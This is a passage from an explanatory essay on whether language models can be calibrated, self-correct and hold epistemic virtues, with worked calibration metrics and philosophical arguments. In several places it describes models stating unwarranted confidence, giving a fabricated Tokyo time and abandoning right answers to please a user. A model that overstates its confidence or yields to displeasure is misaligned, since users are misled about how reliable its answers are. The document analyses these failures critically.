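# Can language models be calibrated and correct themselves? The debate over epistemic virtues in AI

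## What calibration, self-correction and epistemic virtue mean

An epistemic virtue is a stable quality that makes its possessor good at reaching and keeping true beliefs. Some philosophers count good eyesight as one; others reserve the name for traits like intellectual humility. The idea was developed to describe people, and there is now a dispute over whether it also applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The dispute centres on two qualities, calibration and self-correction. A model is calibrated to the extent that its confidence matches how often it is right. It self-corrects when it finds and fixes its own errors.

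Sceptics hold that a model is wholly a product of its training and cannot judge its own reliability. Their opponents hold that a model's behaviour can show both calibration and self-correction, and some add that these emerge when a person presses the model over a long conversation. The two sides disagree partly about evidence, but much of the dispute comes from people using "confidence", "self-correction" and "virtue" in different senses.

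### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process in unusual detail for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and code as well as the models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and was followed by two much shorter stages, one weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, the other towards long documents.

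After base training, a model continues text well but makes an awkward assistant, so developers move to post-training. The Olmo team first trained the model on worked examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse responses (preference tuning), and then rewarded it for responses that did well on a check, such as a correct final answer in mathematics (reinforcement learning). For the 32-billion-weight version, all the stages through base training took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine, but it shapes how the model addresses a person, including how sure it sounds.

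After that, the weights normally stay fixed. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) explains that developers fix a model's weights at deployment and update them rarely, if at all, so a system that works out a hard request today starts from zero if it gets the same request tomorrow. The context, meaning the text the model has before it when it answers, does change during a conversation, and this can alter its behaviour a great deal. A few worked examples in the prompt can get a model to do a new task with no change to its weights, an effect called in-context learning, which *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) discusses. Products with a "memory" also work through the context, by storing notes and putting the relevant ones back in front of the model later. So a model that drops a mistake after a user objects has not unlearned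 it, because a new conversation without those notes starts with the same weights.

### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

A model is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a whole population of answers and is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

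Suppose a model answers twenty questions. It puts 90% confidence on ten of its answers, and seven of those are right. It puts 60% on the other ten, and four are right. The model is overconfident in both groups. There are three standard ways to score its performance.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $N$ answers:

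$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For the twenty answers this is $\tfrac{10}{20}|0.7-0.9|+\tfrac{10}{20}|0.4-0.6|=0.20$, which means the stated confidence is off by twenty percentage points on average. The result also depends on how the answers are binned. If eight of the 60% answers had been right, the model would be twenty points overconfident in the 90% group and twenty points underconfident in the 60% group, and the error would still be 0.20. But if all twenty answers were then pooled in a single bin, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and the error would be zero.

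The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

Each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60% the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is $7(0.01)+3(0.81)+4(0.16)+6(0.36)=5.30$, and dividing by twenty gives 0.265. This score is attractive because it rewards honesty. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that states a probability of $q$ has an expected score of $0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2$, which reaches its minimum of 0.21 at $q=0.7$. Stating 90% instead raises it to 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE is not one, since a model can push it to zero by stating its overall accuracy for every answer.

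Neither number isolates discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. For that researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random right answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac12\Pr(s^{+}=s^{-})$$

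Here $s^{+}$ is the confidence in the right answer and $s^{-}$ the confidence in the wrong one. The example has eleven right answers and nine wrong ones, which make 99 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 42 pairs (seven right answers at 90% against six wrong ones at 60%), the wrong answer has it in 12, and the other 45 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives $(42+22.5)/99\approx0.65$, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

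AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Subtracting twenty points from every score in the example leaves AUROC unchanged, even though the model goes from badly overconfident to perfectly calibrated. The table uses the same twenty answers throughout, eleven of them correct, and varies only the confidence assigned to them. In the ECE calculation, each distinct confidence level is its own bin.

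| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten, 60% on ten (the example) | 0.20 | 0.265 | 0.65 |
| 70% on the first ten, 40% on the others | 0 | 0.225 | 0.65 |
| 55% on all twenty | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |
| 99% on every right answer, 95% on every wrong one | 0.43 | 0.406 | 1.00 |

The last row shows an extreme case, a model that ranks its answers perfectly but is wildly overconfident. Someone who sees a single wrong answer marked "95%" gets no warning. Someone with a long record of the model's graded answers could work out that anything below 97% is wrong and use that threshold to detect errors very well. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call AUROC less useful for deployment because it does not test whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. That seems right for an ordinary user but a little harsh for an operator, who can adjust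 the scores of a model that ranks well so that they match its accuracy. Adjusting the scores would not help the model in the third row, which is calibrated but gives no indication of which answers are more likely to be right.

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. If the model in the example abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%, its accuracy on the questions it does answer rises from 55% to 70%, but it withholds four right answers. That kind of gain requires only good ranking. Calibration matters when the cut-off has to reflect the actual consequences of right and wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. The model answers the ten questions on which it reports 90% confidence, gets seven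 right and three wrong, and scores minus two, which is worse than if it had abstained on all of them. With the recalibrated figures in the second row, it would have abstained and scored zero.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

All of these formulas take a confidence score for granted. Three sources can supply one, and they do not always agree.

Token probabilities come with the machinery. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, each computed from what came before:

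$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers look unlikely even when every token is likely. Ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35. Researchers often correct for this by taking the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which brings the figure back to 0.9. A deeper problem is that the product is the probability of a particular wording, not of the claim it makes. "Paris" and "It is Paris" make the same claim, but the model divides probability between them.

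Researchers can avoid this problem by asking a model the same question many times and counting how often its answers agree in meaning. The answers can differ because software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Semantic entropy, one such method described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), groups two answers together if each implies the other, then measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Agreement cannot reveal an error the model makes every time, such as giving the same wrong date in ten attempts out of ten. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) also notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

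Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a model gives in words or numbers ("I am 80% sure"). Ordinary users see this, along with hedges and refusals, but not the token probabilities. The model generates "80%" as it does any other text, so nothing in its construction forces the number to match the underlying probabilities. In a hybrid method, a researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the reply "true". Published comparisons of these signals reach different conclusions, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which signal performs best can depend on how it is measured, even when the answers are identical. Anyone who claims that a model is calibrated therefore needs to specify which signal they mean.

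A claim about calibration should also specify what the confidence is about. The confidence may concern one particular answer, or the model's chances on a question before it has answered. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, defines the second kind by sampling many answers to the question and comparing the model's forecast with the share that are correct. If six attempts in ten succeed, the right forecast is 60%. Under this definition, a calibrated model has to predict its own behaviour. The model can in principle count how often its answers agree, but finding the share that are correct requires an independent source of truth.

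### Self-correction with and without help

The term "self-correction" covers very different procedures in which a model revises its answer. In intrinsic self-correction, a term that *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) introduced, the model revises its own answer with no outside information about whether it was right. Typically, the model answers, a prompt tells it to review the answer for mistakes, and another prompt asks for an improved version. In externally guided correction, the model also receives feedback from an outside source before revising. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, lists the possible sources: the error message from running a piece of code, a proof checker, a search engine, a person, or a stronger model.

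The survey's list also includes oracle information, meaning the correct answer itself, which has caused much confusion. In the earlier example, nine of the twenty answers were wrong. If an experimenter uses the answer key to have the model retry only those nine, and it gets three right, accuracy rises from 55% to 70%. It could not have fallen, because the model never revised a right answer. Without the key, the model has to choose what to revise, and its best guide is its own confidence, so it retries the ten answers it gave 60% confidence. Four of those were already right. If it corrects two of the six wrong answers but changes two of the four right ones to wrong, accuracy stays at 55%.

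A model may be about as good at producing a better second answer without an answer key as with one, but the key shows it where the errors are. This is why, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues, gains from external feedback do not show that a model can recognize its own mistakes. The paper also ties self-correction to discrimination. A model whose confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones has no good way to choose what to revise, unless reviewing turns up something new.

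Externally guided correction may be more useful than unaided self-correction for most practical purposes, but it supports a claim about the model together with its tools or user, rather than the model alone.

### Virtue as reliability and virtue as character

Virtue epistemology is the branch of philosophy that explains knowledge and good thinking through the qualities of the thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* divides virtue epistemologists roughly into reliabilists, who count faculties such as perception and memory as virtues, and responsibilists, who focus on cultivated character traits such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness.

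Ernest Sosa, who started the modern movement in 1980, is the leading reliabilist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* quotes his short definition of an intellectual virtue, "a quality bound to help maximize one's surplus of truth over error", and then a more careful one, in which a virtue is relative to an environment, a field of propositions and certain conditions. Within those limits, something in the thinker's inner nature makes the thinker mostly reach the truth and avoid error. Human sight, for example, is a virtue for judging the colours of nearby objects in daylight but not in the dark. Sosa later compared belief to archery. A shot can be accurate (it hits), adroit (it shows skill) and apt (it hits because of the skill). For him, a belief that is true because of the believer's competence is knowledge.

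Linda Zagzebski's account of virtue is more demanding. She defines a virtue as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person" with two components, a characteristic motivation towards some end and reliable success in reaching it (*Virtues of the Mind*, 1996, quoted in Stichter's *Virtues as Skills in Virtue Epistemology*). For the intellectual virtues, the motivation is to reach the truth. An open-minded person considers other people's views because she wants to know how things are, and is good at doing so. In *Responses* (2000), Zagzebski replied to John Greco, a critic who thought a reliable cognitive character was enough for knowledge, that "mere machine-like reliability in getting to the truth is not sufficient for knowledge". She was discussing people who have a freakish talent for right answers but cannot explain how they reach them, so the remark is not a judgment about language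 models. She also says that her theory is about human knowledge and that another intelligent species might have different virtues.

Each account has trouble explaining some kinds of knowledge. When the lights go out in a study at night, the person sitting there knows at once that the room has gone dark, without needing courage or carefulness. The Internet Encyclopedia uses this case against any theory on which all knowledge comes from good character. Zagzebski answers similar cases by arguing that perception involves more mental activity than it seems to, and that knowledge with nothing conscious or voluntary in it would be of a very low grade, if it is knowledge at all. Reliabilists have the opposite problem. Persistence and thoroughness explain a scientific discovery better than the scientist's eyesight does, and a theory of what gets people to the truth can hardly leave them out. So the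 camps overlap, and a reliabilist can accept carefulness as a virtue wherever it in fact leads to truth.

### Knowing, and knowing how reliable one is

Sosa draws another distinction, and it comes closer to calibration. Animal knowledge is reliably true belief, belief that is true because of a competence, whether or not the believer has any view about that competence. Reflective knowledge is belief that a view of one's own reliability backs up. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* gives his formula from 2007, in which $K$ stands for animal knowledge and $K^{+}$ for reflective:

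$$K^{+}(p)\leftrightarrow K(K(p))$$

A person knows $p$ reflectively when they have animal knowledge that they know $p$. The standard example of the difference between the two kinds of knowledge is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain can identify objects that they report not seeing. A blindsighted patient who has never heard of this ability may have true beliefs from a reliable source but no grounds for trusting them.

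Reflective knowledge involves assessing risk. Sosa (2015) writes in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action* that a thinker can affirm, deny or suspend judgement on any question, and that choosing well among the three requires judging how likely one is to get the answer right. This judgement, which can be quick and subconscious, takes into account one's skill at such questions, one's current condition, and the situation, such as whether the light is good enough. Suspending judgement properly is therefore an achievement in itself. A person or model that refuses every question avoids all error without showing any competence.

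Stated confidence seems to be a candidate for this second-order assessment, but the constant 55% in the table above is calibrated without assessing any particular answer. Reflective knowledge would require discrimination as well as calibration. The confidence would have to vary with the model's real chances of being right from one question to the next, and do so because of some competence at judging those chances.

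Sceptics have long worried that it is circular for a thinker to use her faculties to find out whether those same faculties are reliable. Sosa accepts the circularity but argues that it is not vicious, since a reliable faculty can help produce a well-founded picture of its own reliability. A similar worry applies to intrinsic self-correction, where the same weights produce both the answer and the verdict on it.

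Perrine, who defends Sosa, sets out two objections from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith. The first is that reflective knowledge is not superior to animal knowledge, and the second is that the distinction does not pick out two kinds of knowledge at all. If Kornblith is right, a calibrated model has one more reliable and useful ability, that of assessing its own answers, but not a higher kind of knowledge.

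### One question on each account

Whether a language model can have the virtue of calibration is a different question for each camp. For a reliabilist, it is close to an engineering question. One chooses the field (say, short factual questions in English), the conditions (the model states a percentage after answering) and the signal, then tests whether the model has the ability and whether it is stable. A model may well be calibrated on trivia but not on law, just as human sight works by day and fails at night. Sosa wrote his theory for thinkers with beliefs, and whether models have beliefs is contested, but the test can use a model's answers instead. *The Polite Liar* (2025) takes roughly this view, applying virtue terms to machines as "functional dispositions in output" rather than as psychological traits.

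On Zagzebski's responsibilist account, an intellectual virtue requires both success and the right motivation, so a model that fails these measurements lacks the virtue, as it does on the reliabilist account. But passing them doesn't establish the motivation, because ECE and Brier scores don't measure whether anything in the model cares about the truth. Good results therefore go most of the way towards establishing the virtue only on the reliabilist account.

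The same split appears with self-correction. Suppose a user asks "Are you sure?" and the model replaces a wrong answer with the right one. The reliabilist wants to know what the model does when its first answer is correct, because a model that changes its answer whenever it is challenged will abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones. The responsibilist wants to know that too, but also whether the model changed its answer because of the evidence or because the user seemed displeased.

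## The case that a model cannot judge its own reliability

Everyone agrees that language models, like people, sometimes misjudge their own reliability. Sceptics go further and claim that a model's judgement of its own reliability is not evidence of how reliable it is, or is not really a judgement at all. They give four main arguments. Few of them set out their reasoning in steps, so the premises below are reconstructions.

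### 1. Dependence on training

1. A model's training fixes everything it says, including what it says about itself.
2. Whatever training fixes reflects the training, not how reliable the model actually is.
3. Therefore a model's statements about its reliability do not reflect how reliable it actually is.

The first premise is close to true. A model's output also depends on its context and on the random choice of tokens, but its response to both comes from training. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes models in terms of transitions between pieces of language and denies that they form beliefs about the world. The paper lists seven ways human and machine thinking differ: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and value. It calls the result "Epistemia", a situation in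 which plausible wording replaces evaluation and people feel that they know something without having judged it.

The second premise is the problem, because people are products of their genes and schooling in much the same way. A family doctor who says "I'm not sure about this rash, see a dermatologist" learned at medical school both what she knows about skin and when to refer a patient. Nobody concludes that her doubt is uninformative. If her teachers corrected her often enough, her training is the reason her doubt now reflects the limits of her skill. Inferring that a belief is unreliable merely from the fact that it has a cause is called the genetic fallacy. The sceptic needs to point to something about a model's origins that makes its self-assessments unlikely to be accurate.

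One candidate is that models have no contact with the world. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, give this idea a mathematical form. Let $D$ be a record of the world, such as an insurer's claims data, $T(D)$ a description of it in words, and $Y$ the output of a model that learned only from the description. The model cannot hold more information about the record than the description does:

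$$I(D;Y)\le I(D;T(D))$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Now take a question $q$ about the record that has $m$ possible answers, and suppose that the description leaves $\eta$ bits of uncertainty about which is right. For $m$ greater than two, the model's chance of error satisfies

$$P(Y\ne q(D))\ge\frac{\eta-1}{\log_2(m-1)}$$

Suppose a year's losses could be any of 17 amounts and the description leaves all 17 equally likely. Then $\eta$ is about 4.09 and the model must be wrong at least 77% of the time. The true figure is higher, since a blind guess among 17 amounts is wrong 94% of the time. The formula does not include the model's size or how long it was trained. Vandeventer and colleagues compare this to experiments in which people described wines and others tried to match the descriptions to the wines. On one reading of the results,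 even experienced tasters often did little better than chance because the descriptions had lost the information needed to match them to the wines.

This point holds for accuracy but not for calibration. If a model's information leaves 17 amounts equally likely, it can give each a probability of about 6% and be perfectly calibrated. Missing information is a reason for low confidence, which the proof does not rule out. People, too, get most of what they know about history or distant countries from descriptions, and many can tell which parts they are unsure of. A user can also put the record itself into the model's context. Vandeventer and colleagues concede that this helps with small problems, but reply that large records don't fit and that the model would still process them in ways it learned from prose.

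Their separate argument about stated confidence bears more directly on the question. They say the model "has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right". That fairly describes what pretraining on human writing would teach. But post-training can then reward or penalise a stated confidence according to whether the answer was right, so whether the description fits a particular model depends on how its developers trained it. All three writers have ties to a company, Duo Dimensio, and their paper promotes a different class of model, which gives readers some reason to look closely at the step from "not by default" to "not by construction".

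A model's training may also differ from a doctor's by aiming at something other than truth, and the third argument is based on this possibility.

### 2. Circularity

1. The same weights produce a model's answer and its report of how likely that answer is to be right.
2. If the reliability of a process is in doubt, nothing the process produces can remove the doubt.
3. Therefore a model's confidence report cannot remove doubt about its answers.

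Sosa addressed this same worry, which William Alston called epistemic circularity in 1986. Suppose a woman wants to show that her eyesight is reliable, so she lists many occasions when she seemed to see a thing and the thing was there. She knows it was there because she looked. Her argument is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, since "my eyesight is reliable" is not one of its premises, but she has to rely on her eyesight to accept them. Alston thought that such an argument could still support its conclusion if her eyesight is reliable. But a crystal-ball gazer could offer an argument of the same form, using the ball to confirm its own past readings.

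Jonathan Vogel (2000) showed how easily this produces a perfect record. In his example, a driver, Roxanne, trusts her petrol gauge without ever having checked it. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and she also notes what the gauge reads. From these she infers that the gauge was right this time. After a few weeks of this, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Her reasoning is plainly faulty, because a broken gauge would have passed the same test. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen (2002) argued that it threatens every theory that lets someone gain knowledge from a source before knowing that the source is reliable.

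A language model can bootstrap too. The model in the earlier example got eleven of twenty questions right. If we ask it to mark its own answers, and it does so by recalling the same facts it used to answer them, it will give itself twenty out of twenty.

Developers can train a model to say which questions it can answer, but Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, see no reason to expect these statements to be more reliable than the rest of its output. If the model's answers are inconsistent, they argue, its learned self-knowledge will be "exactly as inconsistent, and for the exact same reasons".

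They tested consistency by asking seven models, two of them in two versions each, for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia pages, wording each request in 32 slightly different ways. They turned randomness down as far as the software allowed, so nearly all the variation came from the wording. They scored consistency by the chance that two of the 32 answers, picked at random, gave the same date. (If 24 answers give one date and eight give another, the score is $0.75^2+0.25^2$, or 62.5%.) The most consistent model, GPT-4 as it was in July 2023, averaged 70.5%. Only 54.4% of its answers were correct, but when all 32 wordings produced the same date, that date was correct 90.8% of the time.

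The last two figures also provide a reply to the circularity argument. The consistency score comes entirely from the model's own output, but Jacomy and Borra compared the dates with Wikipedia to measure how well the score predicted accuracy. After doing this once, an observer can use consistency as a guide to accuracy on new names without looking each one up. Roxanne could do the same by putting a dipstick in the tank a few times.

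The model on its own has no dipstick. Falcon-7B, a much weaker model in the same experiment, was also perfectly consistent for 20 people, and it was right about one of them. Perfect agreement meant a probably correct answer for GPT-4 and a probably wrong one for Falcon, and nothing in the 32 identical answers could tell either model which situation it was in. So the argument succeeds against a model that has never had any outside check. It has much less force against a model whose developers scored its confidence during training, since its reports then depend partly on those past checks. A person is in a similar position, having learned how far to trust her memory largely by being corrected. (The observer has to trust her own eyes when she reads Wikipedia, so a sceptic who rejects all epistemic circularity will reject human self-assessment along with the model's.)

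The second premise is also too strong if it means that a process that is bad at a task must be just as bad at judging its own performance. Someone who can't recall a minor politician's birthday usually knows that she can't. In the birth-date experiment, answers were more consistent for more famous people, with a correlation of 0.72 between consistency and Wikipedia page views. A model that could recognise an obscure name could therefore lower its confidence without knowing the date any better. In April 2024 Jacomy and Borra also asked ChatGPT directly whether it knew for certain when Jon Micah Sumrall, the singer of a Christian rock band, was born. Sometimes it said yes and gave a wrong date, and sometimes it said no. Most often it suggested that it did not know and then gave a date anyway. They take this as evidence that the model has no self-knowledge. But the most common reply included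 a correct admission of ignorance, which the model then failed to act on. A handful of chats with an old model is too little evidence to decide between these readings.

### 3. Indifference to truth

1. Only a speaker that is concerned with truth can judge how reliable its claims are.
2. Developers train language models to produce likely or pleasing text, so the models are not concerned with truth.
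3. Therefore a language model cannot judge how reliable its claims are.

The argument borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of "bullshit". Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is and wants only to make an impression, like a student who tries to sound as if he has done the reading. Hicks and colleagues (2024) distinguish "hard" bullshit, where the speaker intends to mislead people about what he is up to, from "soft" bullshit, where he merely lacks concern for truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

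They argue that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to say true things. If it does have intentions, those intentions follow from its design, and its designers built it to continue text convincingly. They accept that this will often produce true statements, because convincing text resembles what people write, and people write more truths than falsehoods. But good human bullshit also contains plenty of truth. In an interview in the University of Arkansas's *Hard vs Soft 1*, one of them says that models are at least soft bullshitters because "definitionally, they cannot care about the truth".

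*The Polite Liar* blames post-training rather than pretraining. Human raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. According to the paper, raters favour full, polished answers and mark down "I don't know", so the model learns to sound sure. In one example from October 2024, a commercial model gave the current time in Tokyo to the minute, then apologised and agreed when the user pointed out that it had no access to a clock. The paper uses such cases as illustrations and reports no new measurements. Its claim that truth plays no part in the reward seems exaggerated, since raters will mark down at least the falsehoods they notice.

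*The Polite Liar* also distinguishes calibration from humility. A model whose internal confidence is 70% on each of fifty trivia questions, and which gets exactly 35 right, is perfectly calibrated. But if every reply reads "The answer is X", the user never learns of the doubt, which is a serious failure of communication. The example is a problem for the sceptic because it assumes that the model has an accurate internal estimate of its reliability. The paper says that such a model knows "in a functional sense" that it doesn't know. If that is right, the model can assess its answers, but training has taught it not to report the assessment.

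A claim about what training rewards is a claim about objectives, and developers can change objectives. *The Polite Liar* itself proposes doing so, by rewarding "I don't know" when confidence is low and teaching raters to penalise unsupported assertions. It suggests that training should aim to keep this ratio near one:

$$\Phi=\frac{E[\text{confidence}]}{E[\text{evidence support}]}$$

The top is how firmly the model's wording asserts a claim, and the bottom is how well the evidence supports it. A value far above one indicates bluster and a value far below one indicates needless hedging. The paper concedes that nobody has a good measure of the bottom half. Overlap with retrieved documents depends on which documents are available, for instance, and counting citations may reward padding. But the proposal would be pointless if indifference to truth were part of what a language model is. Olmo 3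 already departs from the pattern the paper describes, because part of its post-training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. (Rewarding correct answers still differs from rewarding honest confidence.)

This reply answers only half of the argument from Hicks and colleagues. If ChatGPT has intentions that follow its design, a different design would give it different ones. If it has no intentions, no change in training can make it care about truth, but then its indifference shows very little about its reliability. A thermometer doesn't care about truth either, and a good one gives the right temperature. Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that a rock doesn't care about truth and still isn't a bullshitter. They say ChatGPT differs because it produces what look like assertions. That difference explains why its errors mislead people, but not why its confidence should fail to match its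 accuracy.

Other philosophers dispute the label "bullshit". Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, defines bullshitting as answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. She argues that models can do this but need not if they have suitable guardrails, and that the tendency depends on the particular model's make-up, just as it varies between people. *AI and Bullshit* holds that AI output is not strictly bullshit, though it has similar defects from similar sources. Wyatt, in the talk slides *Output first*, proposes a definition based only on the quality of a model's output. Under Fisher's and Wyatt's definitions, one could test whether a given model bullshits.

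The same disagreement appears in a debate over whether chatbots can be epistemic authorities, sources to which a person may reasonably defer. Rico Hauswald had proposed that deferring to a model means treating its outputs as signs of the truth, which is reasonable if they are reliable enough. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that a bullshit machine deserves no such respect and that a model cannot take responsibility for what it says. The Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective (2026) published Hauswald's response, "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" His question is a good one, since sailors rely on tide tables even though nobody can hold a tide table to account. But they rely on the tables because accountable people compiled and checked them. The last argument concerns what those people contribute.

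### 4. No reflective control

1. To judge how reliable a claim is, one must understand the grounds for it or assess its source, and stand by it until there is good reason to give it up.
2. Language models do not do this. They pass on claims whose grounds people have already established.
3. Therefore a model cannot judge how reliable its claims are, and a person has to do it.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, starts from a standard distinction between internalist and externalist justification. On the internalist view, a belief is justified by reasons the believer can access. On the externalist view, something outside the believer's awareness can justify it, such as the reliability of the process that produced it. Hila thinks that society needs both kinds but that only the internalist kind produces knowledge. He sets three conditions for what he calls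 reflective knowledge. Thinkers must understand the basis on which a claim counts as true; where they can't, they must consistently evaluate the reliability of their sources; and they have a duty to do both within their areas of competence. He argues that models reliably transmit information but do not possess the justification for it. An encyclopedia can likewise pass on a chemist's result without having any grounds for believing it.

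*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), by writers at the University of Toronto, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that model outputs fall short of knowledge because they lack reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment. Roughly, a knower monitors her own thinking, does not abandon a claim without a reason, and accepts that she must defend her claims or take them back. The paper draws on the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who divides the mind into an autonomous part that responds automatically, an algorithmic part that computes, and a reflective part that decides what to think about and when to stop. According to the paper, models have strong autonomous and algorithmic abilities, but only people have reflective control.

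The encyclopedia comparison fails when a model answers a question that no one has answered before. If a user invents a scheduling puzzle and the model solves it, the model cannot be passing on an established solution. It does rely on rules of logic that people established, but human puzzle solvers learned those rules from other people too. Models may also be able to meet Hila's second condition. A model with two conflicting documents in its context might give more weight to the one with better evidence, and an experimenter can check whether it does so consistently. If it sorts good sources from bad as well as a careful reader would, a sceptic who says it only imitates evaluation is disagreeing about what counts as "evaluation", much as Kornblith doubts that reflective knowledge is a separate kind of knowledge.

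An experimenter can also challenge a model's answers, with and without new evidence, and observe how much it resists revising them. More resistance is not always better, since a model that never revised its answers could not correct itself. A model should revise them more readily for good reasons than for bad ones.

Normative commitment is harder to supply by training. A person who gives bad advice can lose her reputation or her licence, and she remembers what happened. A model with fixed weights usually keeps no trace of it, and no penalty affects the model. This is the best reason to say that a person must remain involved, and it overlaps with Mizrahi's point about responsibility. But it gives the person a different job from the one in the conclusion above. She has to answer for what happens when people rely on a claim, but she can let a machine do much of the work of estimating reliability,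 as a hospital answers for test results that its laboratory equipment produces.

The Toronto paper proposes a "Knowledge-Building Partner", an AI system that supports an inquiry without being the authority on its results. The model can contribute patterns and hypotheses, and the person keeps reflective control. Vandeventer and colleagues instead use a language model to translate the user's question and put the result into words, while a separate model, built on the original data, does the reasoning and supplies the uncertainty. So even if a language model can't assess itself, a human doesn't necessarily have to do it.

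Hila describes a problem with leaving humans to judge a model's reliability. When a model is usually right, people have less reason to understand its answers for themselves, and over time fewer of them can. He recommends guidelines for individuals, norms within institutions and, if necessary, legislation. The problem is worst on questions that people could not have answered alone, which is also where dividing the work with a model matters most. If they cannot follow a proof, for example, their approval does little to confirm that it is correct.

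### Which premises experiments can test

Some of the disputed premises are about what words like "judge" and "knowledge" mean, and no measurement could refute them. Others are claims about how models behave.

| Premise | Kind | What would count for or against it |
|---|---|---|
| What training instils does not reflect the model's actual reliability | Testable | Whether confidence rises and falls with accuracy on new questions |
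| A process in doubt cannot vouch for itself | Conceptual | Arguments about circularity, which apply to people as well |
| A model's self-assessments are no more reliable than its answers | Testable | Scoring both on the same questions |
| Judging reliability requires concern for truth | Conceptual | The choice between reliabilist and responsibilist accounts of virtue |
| Training rewards pleasing text over true text | Testable, model by model | What the reward measures, and calibration before and after training |
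| Judging reliability requires access to grounds and a commitment to one's claims | Conceptual | Arguments about what knowledge is |
| Models only pass on what people have established | Partly testable | Performance on new problems, though people may disagree about what counts as new |
| Models give up claims without good reason | Testable | Challenges to right and wrong answers, with and without new evidence |

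Experiments on existing models can show that they judge their reliability badly, but the claim that no model can judge its own reliability depends on the conceptual premises. A sceptic who relies on those premises has to accept the awkward consequence that a model could be right about 80% of the time whenever it reported 80% confidence, on every subject anyone tried, and still not count as judging its own reliability. That may be the correct use of the word "judge", but it would give a user no reason to ignore the model's reported confidence.

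## The case that a model can have epistemic virtues

Reliabilists, who think of an epistemic virtue as a reliable ability, have little reason to accept the sceptics' conceptual premises. On their view, a model has to get things right because of some ability it has, but it does not have to care about truth or answer for its claims. They can argue this without claiming anything about a model's inner life. Other defenders argue that virtues are traits developers can specify and train, or that they appear only when a person keeps questioning a model and holds it to a standard.

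### Reliable abilities and where they come from

Reliabilists count sight and memory as virtues, although people owe these abilities largely to evolution and didn't choose or work for them. By the same reasoning, a model's ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones can be a virtue even though a company produced it. A reliabilist can therefore grant that training determines everything a model says and still ask how often its self-assessments are right.

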